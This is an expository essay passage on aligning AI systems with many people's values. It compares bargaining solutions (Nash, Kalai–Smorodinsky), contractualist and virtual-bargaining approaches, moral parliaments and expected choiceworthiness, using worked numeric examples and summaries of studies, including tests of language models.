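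In an online discussion in 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who favours bargaining as a way to combine many users' values, proposed including in the bargain only people alive when the AI system starts. She argued that the system can identify and learn from existing people only, and that only their support is necessary to launch it. If those people want future people and animals to fare well, their own utilities will reflect that.

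Another participant asked what would happen if 90 per cent of users wanted to admit future people as equal parties later and the other 10 per cent refused to give up any of their influence. Kosoy replied that the 10 per cent would permanently keep roughly 10 per cent of the power. She wanted their support and thought this downside acceptable. Her argument is about whose cooperation the project needs, and it may be sound politics. Someone who thinks that animals or future people have claims of their own must defend their inclusion on moral grounds, because the logic of bargaining gives the powerful no reason to admit them.

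### Power as a limit on the rule

In the same discussion, Kosoy listed what she wants from a method that serves many users. It should be acceptable to her, to the vast majority of people and to key stakeholders, presumably governments, companies and others who could block the project. By "acceptable" she means much better than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and good enough that starting a war or an AI race to get something better would not be worthwhile. The method should also leave as few Pareto improvements unused as possible, and stand out enough for people to coordinate on it, as strangers who have to meet in a city might all choose the main station.

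Acceptability to key stakeholders depends on power. A government with a strong AI programme can demand more than one without, because it can credibly threaten to act alone. Acceptability to the majority is partly idealised, because Kosoy means people who have thought the matter through and argue in good faith. Both conditions only exclude methods that too many people, or people who are too powerful, would reject, and neither requires a prediction of what the parties would settle on if they bargained.

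Suppose the forecast for Ana and Ben is (8, 2), and Ana will cooperate with any arrangement that gives her at least 5. A system that carries out the predicted bargain gives her 8. A system that applies Nash's solution to the acceptable outcomes gives her 6, because (6, 3) already meets her minimum. If she would walk away from anything below 7, the rule selects (7, 2.5), the smallest change that keeps her cooperating. Her power narrows the set of outcomes, and the rule chooses among those that remain.

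Limits of this kind also reduce the reward for gathering power. Under Nash's solution, Ana gains nothing by raising her minimum from 2 to 5, and she benefits only once it exceeds 6. She does gain under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A minimum of 5 lowers the most Ben can get from 4 to 3.5, which moves the solution from (7.2, 2.4) to about (7.6, 2.2), even though Ana would have accepted the original outcome. Builders who prefer that solution can avoid the problem by computing it first and applying the limit afterwards.

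Kosoy's conditions allow more than one rule. For Ana and Ben, several efficient divisions might satisfy everyone's minimum. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* describes bargaining problems as situations with several efficient but incompatible norms. Kosoy's preference for something easy to coordinate on favours simple rules over ones with many adjustable weights, which makes it harder to justify adding needs and desert.

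The conditions also don't guarantee decent treatment for everyone. Kosoy notes that Nash's solution might serve a notorious person badly if millions of others want to see him suffer. Her disagreement point is that everyone dies, so he would still end up better off than that, but perhaps worse off than if the others had left him alone. Most people and every government might accept this result. To protect him, the builders would have to include a right in the rule or choose a different rule.

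Builders who follow Kosoy's approach still have to predict what Ana would refuse, and she has a motive to overstate it. But their estimate needs to be accurate only near the point where her minimum starts to affect the outcome. If her true minimum is 5 and they estimate 4, Nash's solution gives (6, 3) either way.

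## Agreement under idealised conditions

Kosoy's test of acceptability is already slightly idealised, because she asks what most people would accept after thinking the matter through. Other researchers idealise much more, proposing that an AI system should carry out the agreement its stakeholders would reach if they were well informed, impartial or equally placed. On this approach, Ben's dislike of arguing would not lose him any hours, and nobody would have to reduce fairness to a formula. Philosophers call theories that derive right conduct from such agreements contractualist.

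### Norms negotiated for each kind of system

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards that their stakeholders negotiate, instead of maximising everyone's combined preferences. The standards would depend on the system's job. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user within limits that protect other people. If most people would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, adding up their preferences favours building it. A negotiated standard could instead give copyright holders a veto, perhaps because everyone would prefer that policy once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

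The case for this approach is largely practical. A system that maximised humanity's combined preferences would need enormous knowledge and power, and no developer able to build it has an incentive to make it impartial. Norms are less demanding, and self-interested developers can accept them as long as everyone gains. The public can also debate a standard more easily than a training procedure. Finally, contractualism doesn't require a single scale for ranking all outcomes, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt people will ever share.

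They leave open what makes an agreement fair. On a thin account, which they link to Gauthier and Binmore, an agreement may be fair if everyone gains from a fair starting position and some symmetry conditions hold. On a thicker account, which they link to Rawls and Scanlon and prefer, builders must justify a standard to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. The thin account leads back to rules like Nash's, but the thicker one has no formula because someone has to judge which objections are reasonable.

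Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when stakeholders don't agree, a system could follow the norms they would hypothetically agree to. This would also avoid the need for constant negotiation. If a system hardly affects outsiders, the parties can each run their own and lose only the gains from sharing, as Ana and Ben would if they bought two smaller machines. Disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others, because it can lead to conflict or exploitation. For these systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They add that agreeing on norms should be much easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences, so disagreement is a bigger problem for approaches that add up preferences.

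Of these answers, separate systems suit office work but not weapons. The hope for safety standards is a political forecast that could be wrong. Hypothetical agreement can be used in every case, but only if someone can work out what people who disagree would have agreed to.

### Acting on a deal nobody has made

Every day, people work out what others would agree to when they can't ask them. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues give the example of a hungry office worker who knows that an absent colleague keeps granola bars in her desk. He asks himself whether she would let him have one. Similarly, doctors give unconscious patients life-saving care because they presume the patients would consent.

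The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater and their co-authors developed a theory of this kind of reasoning called virtual bargaining. It holds that people often coordinate by working out what they would agree to if they could talk, and then acting as if they had agreed. Standard game theory instead predicts an equilibrium, which in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma means both players cheat. Players who ask what they would have agreed to will both cooperate. Levine and colleagues report that people in experimental games often choose mutually beneficial outcomes that are not equilibria. But the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments that Binmore cites suggest these imagined deals can be fragile when money is at stake.

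Virtual bargaining also seems to affect moral judgment. In a 2024 study that Levine and colleagues describe, participants read about someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of reach. The participants' judgments best fitted a model in which painting the house is permissible if the neighbour would have agreed to it for the share of the money he receives. Models based on fixed rules or on total welfare fitted less well.

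Suppose Ben is on a long flight, and the shared system is due to spend six hours on his work. Ana needs those hours for an urgent job and could give him two extra hours a day for the next four days in return. If his work can wait, he would presumably accept eight hours later for six now, so she has a good reason to go ahead. But he might also accept seven. Whether Ben would agree determines only the minimum Ana must offer, and if she always offers the minimum, she keeps nearly all the gain from every such exchange. Predicting how they would divide the gain requires a theory of bargaining. Levine and colleagues use Nash's solution for illustration, but note that real bargains also depend on reputation, precedent and other factors that formal models usually leave out.

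### Cheaper substitutes for an ideal agreement

Levine and colleagues propose resource-rational contractualism as an explanation of how people make moral judgments. Imagining a negotiation takes effort, so they think people do it only when a better answer is worth the trouble, and otherwise rely on shortcuts. On their account, a rule such as "don't take other people's things" is a stored result of past bargains.

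*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* turns the explanation into a recommendation. The ideal is what rational parties would agree to with perfect information and unlimited time. An AI system can't work that out for every decision, so it should choose among approximations case by case. It can bring people together to negotiate, simulate their negotiation, or reuse an earlier result. The agreement can cover a single case, the weight that each person's welfare should get, or a general rule.

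| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | The system simulates | The system reuses a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | a citizens' assembly on one issue | virtual bargaining | precedents |
| Weights on people's welfare | public health bodies setting priorities | judging how much weight each person would think an action gave them | stored weights, perhaps equal ones |
| A rule | a legislature | imagining that everyone followed the rule | stored rules |

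Stored rules take little computation to apply, but they can fail in unusual cases. For example, a town might ban noise after 10 pm, but one New Year's Eve every affected neighbour is invited to a party and agrees that it can go on late. A police officer who didn't know this would reasonably stop the party. An AI system that knew about the agreement, and understood the ban as an estimate of what neighbours would normally agree to, could allow an exception. But a system that can make such exceptions will break rules meant to protect people if it overestimates their consent.

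The paper suggests a formula for choosing a method. If method m leads to arrangement x_m, the system should pick the method with the highest expected value of

Δu_1(x_m) × ... × Δu_n(x_m) − C(m, x_m),

where the Δu terms are the parties' gains and C is the cost of using the method, such as computing time or the trouble of asking people questions. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile if the extra information raises the expected Nash product by more than the simulation costs.

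Subtracting the cost makes the formula depend on arbitrary units, unlike Nash's solution. Suppose a stored rule would give Ana and Ben (8, 2), with a product of 16. A simulation would find (6, 3), with a product of 18, at an extra cost of 3. The stored rule scores higher, 16 to 15. If we count one unit per hour for Ben instead of half a unit, the products become 32 and 36, and the simulation scores higher, 33 to 32, although the owners and the cost have not changed. Comparing the cost with the percentage rise in the product, which is 12.5 per cent on either scale, would avoid the problem.

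The researchers also tested whether language models can use these methods. They developed their prompts on 130 cases, then wrote 240 more about decisions an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In the easy half, following the usual rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects.

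Four models answered under four prompts. When told to apply rules, they wrote little and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. When told to choose between these methods according to the stakes and how unusual the case was, they were highly accurate and wrote a moderate amount. With a minimal prompt, they gave only an answer and were reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard cases. The prompt to choose a method helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model tested.

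The researchers decided the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal as their standard, and designed the hard cases so that a bargain would work better than the rule. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow these methods when told to, but not that simulated bargains are morally better than rules or that a model can tell what a real colleague would consent to.

The journal that published the psychological theory also published more than two dozen commentaries on it. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory has more trouble with ordinary moral judgments than its proponents admit, such as those about animals and people not yet born. An AI system that used the theory as a standard would inherit the problem of Ana's hens. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield, in *The third axis*, object that the model starts too late,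 because a useful contract also depends on finding reliable partners. A simulated Ben might keep every promise when the real one would not. Levine, Chater and colleagues reply in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* that the commentaries helped clarify the theory's limits, and they use them to revise it.

### Which compromise people prefer

The Nash product would be easier to defend as a measure of the ideal agreement if people thought that it picks good compromises. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared it with the sum of utilities. They recruited adults in the United States online through Mechanical Turk, with 102 in each of four conditions. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". Depending on the version,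 the proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or costs, or help people live longer.

In one scenario, the first proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by 51 dollars for one group and by 1 dollar for each of the other two. The second cut it by 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and the third by 51 dollars for every group. The second proposal has the largest sum of savings, 203 dollars against 153 for the third, but the third has the largest product, about 133,000 against about 10,000.

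The main scenarios used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101. In 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios, the proposal with the highest sum was different from the one with the highest product, and Moore and colleagues tested 18 of these. Some participants saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the highest sum had the largest area. Others saw a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the highest product had the largest volume. The rest saw both charts or neither.

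| Chart shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) |
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |

The other participants chose the remaining proposal. The charts don't seem to have created the preference for the product, since the product did best with the chart designed to display the sum. But the charts did help people understand the task. When the product and the sum favoured the same proposal, 64 to 76 per cent of participants with charts chose it, compared with 42 per cent of those without. Participants also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality, and to a rule that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

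This is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence for Nash's solution in particular. The word "compromise" may suggest that everyone should get something. The amounts were also in dollars, days, minutes and years, which are not utilities. Moore and colleagues note that maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so a participant who thinks each extra dollar matters less than the one before could add up benefits and still choose the proposal with the largest product. Because each scenario used the same unit for all three groups, the experiment couldn't test whether people accept Nash's axiom of scale invariance.

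Moore and colleagues gave language models the same choices. GPT-4 preferred the product even more strongly than the human participants, but was less reliable than they were when the product and the sum agreed. Smaller models often performed close to chance. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In practice, the sum and the product seldom disagree. Moore and colleagues applied both formulas to existing datasets and found that they gave different answers in about 1.5 per cent of cases in a large collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and in 0.7 per cent of cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom self-driving cars should spare. They point out that even a small share can add up to many decisions once automated systems make them.

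### Training a model by making it negotiate

Simulated agreement can also be used to train a model. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, a dilemma and opposing personas, such as one that wanted to cut costs and one that wanted the highest quality. Another model had generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of personas. The copies negotiated for up to seven rounds, stopping early if a judge model decided they had settled on a concrete plan. One copy then wrote up the solution, and the judge model scored it from 0 to 5, giving zero if the two hadn't agreed. The system ran eight negotiations for each dilemma and adjusted the model to make the kinds of dialogue that scored above average more likely.

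On held-out dilemmas, the rate of agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent during training, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A separate judge model, GPT-5.2, compared pairs of written solutions and preferred the trained model's handling of conflict to the original model's in 57 or 63 per cent of comparisons, depending on how the models generated their text. Against a model trained towards the same objective without negotiation, the figures were 68 and 73 per cent. The model trained without negotiation was worse at resolving conflicts than the untrained one, so negotiation may have prevented that decline. But Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't test the parts of their method separately, so the gains might come from the dilemmas or the personas instead of the negotiation. They also warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

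One example shows how hard the results are to interpret. A therapist learns that a client committed a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommends guiding the client towards a voluntary confession and claims that this "ensures" the innocent person's exoneration. But the client can refuse, which would leave the therapist with the original dilemma. The judge criticised the untrained model for overpromising in the same way, yet preferred the trained model's answer.

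The score measured "Collective Agency", an objective made up of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, rather than how much either persona gained. The researchers also instructed both copies to promote this objective and to consider each other's aims. Agreement was necessary for a good score, but which agreements scored better depended on the researchers' scoring guide. The negotiation therefore trained the model towards a standard its designers had already chosen.

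### When an idealised prediction becomes a rule

Builders who simulate Ana and Ben's agreement also have to choose a standard, though they may do so less openly. Suppose the forecast is (10, 1) because Ben gives way under pressure. If the builders ask what the two would agree to if Ben didn't mind arguing, the answer might be (8, 2), because he is still twice as impatient as Ana. If they also make both people equally patient and fully informed, and let them exchange offers quickly, Rubinstein's model leads to (6, 3). This is Nash's solution, which the builders could have calculated faster without a simulation.

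Different idealisations lead to different rules. Moulin's auction with equally rational players gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The builders could also make the owners impartial by placing them behind a veil of ignorance, where neither knows which owner she will turn out to be. Harsanyi thought that someone behind the veil should treat each position as equally likely and maximise expected utility, which gives (12, 0) on the scales used here. Rawls also accepted the veil, but thought that she should make the worst position as good as possible, which gives (4, 4) if the two scales are comparable.

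Full information and rationality don't guarantee a fair agreement. Levine and colleagues discuss a worker who accepts very low pay and terrible conditions because she has no better option. She may understand her position perfectly. They note that Nash's solution predicts a deal in the employer's favour, that many people find such a deal wrong, and that their theory doesn't fully explain why. Similarly, if Ana could get 8 units without Ben and he could get nothing without her, the two owners would settle at (10, 1) even if they were fully informed and equally patient. Builders who think this is unfair have to equalise the owners' bargaining positions as well as their knowledge, and the builders need a reason for doing so that comes from outside the bargain.

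Even defining an informed person requires a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's preferences change through learning, but also through drift, new values, and adaptation to oppressive circumstances, so later preferences are not always better informed than earlier ones. If Ben would stop wanting so many hours after a year of getting very few, the builders must decide whether to simulate him as he was before that year or after it.

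Full impartiality causes a further problem. If Ana and Ben have the same information and neither favours their own interests, they have nothing left to bargain about. Each would reach the same decision alone, for the same reasons, and calling that decision an agreement adds nothing to those reasons.

Nash's theorem implies that some simulated negotiations are equivalent to applying a rule. If a negotiation always gives one result, which depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, and these results satisfy his four axioms, then it must produce Nash's solution, whatever the simulated people say to each other. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* comes close to accepting this equivalence when it measures the ideal by the Nash product, though it describes that as only one possible formalisation. Under that formalisation, a simulated bargain is an estimate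 of the rule's result, so it can't also be independent evidence that the rule is fair.

### What a process can add

A defender of simulated negotiation can reply that its results should depend on more than utilities. The paper gives the example of a road sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". A doctor driving an ordinary car to see a patient should probably be allowed through, while an ambulance driver on a social visit should not. Nobody wrote these exceptions down, but people can work them out if they understand what the sign is for. Nash's formula can't be applied until someone has listed the options and estimated what each is worth to the people involved.

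Negotiators can also discover new options. Ana and Ben might notice that two of their tasks need the same data, so an hour spent preparing it would help them both. This would enlarge the feasible set, which a formula takes as given. Ben might also explain that one of his tasks is for a sick relative, and Ana might change her mind about what she wants. I find this reply a convincing argument against using a formula alone, because much of the moral reasoning goes into choosing the formula's inputs.

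But a process can also respond to bad reasons. It may favour Ana because she writes better or Ben because he sounds more upset, and the builders need a standard to tell these influences from genuine claims. A simulated negotiation can include only the considerations that the model generates, and the real Ben isn't there to add one or to object. Talking to the actual owners, where practical, is better because they can do both. After hearing every argument, though, Ana may still want (8, 2) and Ben (4, 4). Deliberation can establish the options and claims, but resolving the remaining conflict requires something else.

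Builders can at least rerun a simulated negotiation with the owners' names swapped, or with Ben's case written more forcefully but with the same facts. If his share changes, something other than his reasons is affecting the outcome.

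## Bargaining compared with voting and with adding up values

Ana and Ben disagree about who should get the computing time. Many of the people an AI system serves will also disagree about what is right. People usually settle such disagreements by voting or by adding up how much each option is worth on each view. Both methods are simpler than a bargaining rule, so anyone who proposes a bargaining rule has to show what voting and adding up values leave out.

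Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, criticises two alignment targets. The first is the verdict of a "moral parliament", real or simulated, whose members represent the stakeholders' moral views. The second is socially expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral view is the strength of the reasons for it according to that view, and its socially expected choiceworthiness is a weighted sum of these scores across the views people hold. Lloyd argues that both targets face several problems, above all that they fail to select attractive compromises when these are available, and he defends a target based on bargaining theory instead.

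### An example with three options

Suppose an AI system that answers medical questions needs a policy on assisted dying. Under policy A it refuses to discuss the subject. Under B it answers every question in full. Under C it gives general information and refers people to a doctor. On moral grounds, group 1, with 60 per cent of the stakeholders, favours A, and group 2 favours B. Each group rates C nearly as highly as its favourite.

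| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's score (60%) | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Group 2's score (40%) | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Weighted sum | 6 | 40 | 36.8 |
| Weighted Nash product | 0 | 0 | 20.1 |

A majority vote picks A. Asking people to rank all three options doesn't change the result, because A still beats each of the others by 60 to 40. A also wins a Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C would be a poor compromise if it were worth only 1 to group 1 and 10 to group 2, but the rankings would be the same, so any method that uses only rankings would give the same result in both cases.

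Approval voting, in which people mark every option they find acceptable, would pick C if everyone marked it. But group 1 can secure A by marking only A, so it has a reason to hide that it finds C acceptable.

B has the highest weighted sum. If we moved from B to C, group 1 would gain only 8 points and group 2 would lose 20. Weighted by group size, that is a gain of 4.8 and a loss of 8.

The Nash solution, weighted by group size, maximises

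u_1^0.6 × u_2^0.4,

measured here from (0, 0), the worst score on each view. It picks C, since A and B each leave one group with nothing. Lotteries don't change the result. The best lottery between A and B gives A a 60 per cent chance and has a product of only 12.8. Mixing a little of A into C doesn't help either. Each percentage point of probability moved from C to A raises group 1's expected score by 0.25 per cent and lowers group 2's by 1 per cent. Moving towards B does the reverse.

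C remains the Nash solution as long as neither group has more than 80 per cent of the stakeholders. If group 1 had 90 per cent, the solution would be a coin toss between A and C, so even a small minority would keep some influence.

### What the sum gets wrong, if anything

Dividing group 2's scores by ten makes them 0, 10 and 8 and leaves the Nash solution unchanged. The weighted sums become 6 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C, so adding up also picks the compromise. It does so whenever group 2's favourite is worth between 3.75 and 60 on group 1's scale, provided that group 2 values C at 80 per cent of its favourite. The sum misses this compromise only when one group's scores are much larger than the other's.

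Whether choosing B is a mistake depends on what the 100 means. Suppose both groups score policies by the suffering they prevent, and group 2 believes B prevents ten times as much as group 1 believes A does. Someone who takes both views seriously then has a reason to choose B. If group 2 just reported its scores on a longer scale, B wins only because of that scale. The Nash solution ignores the difference in size between the scores in both cases.

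The Nash solution ignores how much more some people have at stake than others, which can be a serious fault. Suppose there are only two policies, one slightly more convenient for 99 per cent of people and the other sparing the remaining 1 per cent from severe harm. If gains are measured from each group's worst outcome, the weighted Nash solution gives the minority a 1 per cent chance of getting its way, however severe the harm. A sum of comparable utilities could protect the minority, and so could a right that excludes the harmful policy from the start.

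Comparing moral views may be harder than comparing people's interests. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) contrasts a morality of absolute prohibitions with a form of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. These views don't share basic categories, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to have ten times as much at stake as the other. A bargaining rule avoids that comparison, but it still requires numbers for how good each option is according to each view. If group 1 thinks that discussing assisted dying is always forbidden, it may deny that C is worth 80 per cent of A, or that any risk of B is worth taking for a benefit.

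### Moral theories as bargainers

Philosophers first developed these ideas for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Nick Bostrom and others suggested that she imagine a parliament in which delegates represent the theories and reach decisions by bargaining and voting. In *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give each theory influence in proportion to the person's confidence in it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue for a parliamentary approach to AI alignment.

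Moral parliaments face a problem known from political theory, that every option can lose a majority vote to another. Suppose, for example, that one of three equal blocs ranks X above Y above Z, another Y above Z above X, and the last Z above X above Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the parliament's decision may depend on the order of the votes. It also depends on how much the delegates bargain before they vote, which the basic proposal leaves open.

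Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, made the proposal exact by leaving out the voting. They treat each theory as a party to a bargaining problem and choose the option that maximises

(u_1 − d_1)^p_1 × ... × (u_n − d_n)^p_n,

where u_i is the option's choiceworthiness on theory i, d_i is the value of disagreement on that theory, and p_i is the person's credence, her degree of confidence that the theory is true.

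These weights stop a theory from gaining influence by being split. If someone gives 60 per cent credence to utilitarianism and then divides it into two identical versions with 30 per cent each, the product doesn't change. The same holds for groups of people weighted by size. Dividing group 1 into two halves with the same view would leave the weighted solution at C, whereas Ana's side gained from her partner's arrival because the unweighted product counted one more party.

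Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a case structured like A, B and C. Each of two theories assigns 1 to its own top option, 0 to the other theory's top option and 0.7 to a third option. The Nash solution is the third option whenever the person's credence in each theory is between 30 and 70 per cent. If the third option is unavailable and the disagreement point is the worst available score on each theory, the solution is a lottery that selects each theory's top option with a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory.

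The main rival to bargaining is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. The person averages the theories' scores, weighted by her credences, and picks the option with the highest average. Lloyd's social version applies the method to the views of many people instead of one person's credences. This needs some justification, because a moral view isn't 60 per cent likely to be true just because 60 per cent of people hold it. Bargaining arguably fits groups better than it fits one person's doubts, because people, unlike theories, can literally negotiate and can complain if the system disregards their views.

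### Small credences and enormous stakes

A person who maximises expected choiceworthiness can act almost entirely on a theory she considers very unlikely, which philosophers call fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. She reads that about 10^19 insects are alive at any one time, multiplies that number by her tiny credence that they are sentient, and decides to devote nearly all her time and money to reducing insect suffering. In an AI system that adds up people's moral scores, a group with 1 per cent of the stakeholders could prevail on every question by claiming that the stakes were a thousand times higher than everyone else thought.

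The Nash solution is more resistant than adding up values to a theory with very large scores, because multiplying all of one theory's scores by a thousand does not change the solution. In a choice between two options, if disagreement would give each theory its worst score, a theory with 1 per cent credence gets a 1 per cent chance of deciding the outcome.

But the resistance isn't complete. Suppose the theory with 99 per cent credence assigns 1 to its preferred option, 0 to the other option and −100 to disagreement. The remaining theory assigns 1 to its own preferred option and 0 to both the alternative and disagreement. The Nash solution then picks the unlikely theory's preferred option outright. That option is already 100 better than disagreement for the likely theory, whose own preferred option would add only 1 per cent to that gain and leave the unlikely theory with no gain at all.

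Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't say whether resistance to fanaticism is an advantage, since some philosophers think that very large stakes should dominate even when improbable. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider it an advantage. The case for resistance seems stronger for a public AI system than for one person like Heiyau, because political groups have a strong incentive to exaggerate the stakes, while she has no reason to deceive herself about them.

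### Doubts about bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt favour a version of expected choiceworthiness that puts the theories' scores on a common scale before adding them, for example by giving each theory the same range or standard deviation. In the assisted dying example, a sum with equal ranges and the Nash solution both pick C when no group is larger than 80 per cent of the stakeholders. Above that size, the methods differ. With 90 per cent of the stakeholders in group 1, the rescaled sum picks A, whereas the Nash solution gives C an even chance.

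Rescaling can also make a choice depend on options nobody wants. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether to accept a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures or one that counts only humans. On the first theory, cash transfers score 10, leaflets promoting veganism 20 and the local eradication of a disease 15. On the second, they score 10, 0 and 9. If Abdullah has equal credence in the theories and rescales both to run from 0 to 1, eradication has the highest sum. Then a fourth applicant proposes to inject rats with huge numbers of random chemicals in the hope of treating migraine, which scores −50 on the first theory and 0 on the second. Adding this option widens the first theory's range, so rescaling shrinks the differences between the other three options on that theory. Cash transfers now have the highest sum, at 1.86 compared with 1.83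 for eradication.

Bargaining has the same weakness if the rat experiments can worsen the disagreement point. Either method can avoid it by ignoring inefficient options when setting the scale or the disagreement point, so the two are roughly even in this respect.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think bargaining does worse on two other points. The first is that it treats dividing resources and drawing lots as equivalent when they have the same expected value. Their example is James, who can spend his charitable budget on poverty or animal welfare and has no idea how to compare them. Many people in his position want to divide the money. If each theory values every dollar equally and his credence is evenly split, the Nash solution allows him either to give half to each cause or to toss a coin and give everything to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide the money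 would be just as happy with the coin toss. So the appeal of compromise may have little to do with what the Nash product measures.

Their other objection concerns how much the method considers at once. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to spend a million dollars on preventing human extinction or on helping homeless people. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the money matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing does. These are the scores of the four combinations, with utilitarianism first:

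| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the questions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives both theories an expected score of 0. If she treats them as one decision, the solution is to follow each theory on the question where it has more at stake. She lets the two people die and funds the prevention of extinction, a combination that both theories score at 9. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness leads to this better result either way, because choosing the option with the higher sum on each question also gives the highest total.

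Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Nobody can plan a whole life as a single decision, and they say any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a natural grouping exists, because a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time, and Jenny can easily decide both questions together.

The reply is promising for people but less clear for AI systems. The designers of an AI system can adopt a policy for millions of future decisions at once, so they may have an enormous number of plans to choose from. That would allow many useful trades between moral views, but finding the best combination could take far more computing than settling each question separately. If the designers add up scores instead, they can settle the questions one at a time, as long as every view treats the questions as independent.

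In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining. They repeat that conclusion in the abstract of the 2023 working paper. In the published article (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024), they instead call it an open question which approach is better.

### Dividing resources in proportion

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining from a different starting point, the case of Jane, who wants to give away her fortune. She has some credence in a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and some in another that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences, as some large philanthropists already seem to do. Maximising expected choiceworthiness seldom leads to such a split. Suppose Jane has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which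 a dollar is worth 5 if spent on deworming and 1 if spent on soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory with those values reversed. If the values are comparable across the theories, a dollar for deworming is worth 3.4 on average and a dollar for soup kitchens 2.6, so she should give everything to deworming.

Their alternative, a "moral marketplace", develops an idea from Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). It treats each theory as an agent that owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in that theory. Each agent can spend its share alone or make a deal with the others, and the disagreement point is the result if each agent spends its share alone. Jane's theories have nothing to trade, so her money stays divided.

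A deal becomes worthwhile when the theories would otherwise work against each other. Suppose Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favours more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people wrongs them. If each theory spends its half, one pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories see some value in bed nets against malaria. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and bed nets. The theories' scores are

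10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Spending separately gives each theory a score of 0. The Nash solution puts everything into bed nets and gives each a score of 3.

The outcome depends on each theory's share of the money. If Jane had 70 per cent credence in utilitarianism, that theory would score 4 without a deal, so a deal worth 3 would leave it worse off. The Nash solution, calculated from the new disagreement point, would put about a third of the money into fertility treatment and the rest into bed nets.

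This approach would suit an AI system whose resources can be divided. If Ana and Ben each owned half of the system's twelve hours, they would start at (6, 3). No trade could benefit both of them, so the marketplace would leave them at the Nash solution. A person's credences determine how much each of her theories owns, but Ana and Ben's shares have no such basis, so somebody would have to justify the equal split by judging what co-owners deserve.

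When the choice is indivisible, like the policy on assisted dying, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery instead. A theory with 40 per cent credence gets a 40 per cent chance of deciding, and the theories can make deals before the draw. Without a deal, the groups in the example would expect scores of 6 and 40. Both prefer C, which gives them 8 and 80. C is also the Nash solution when the expected scores from the draw are the disagreement point.

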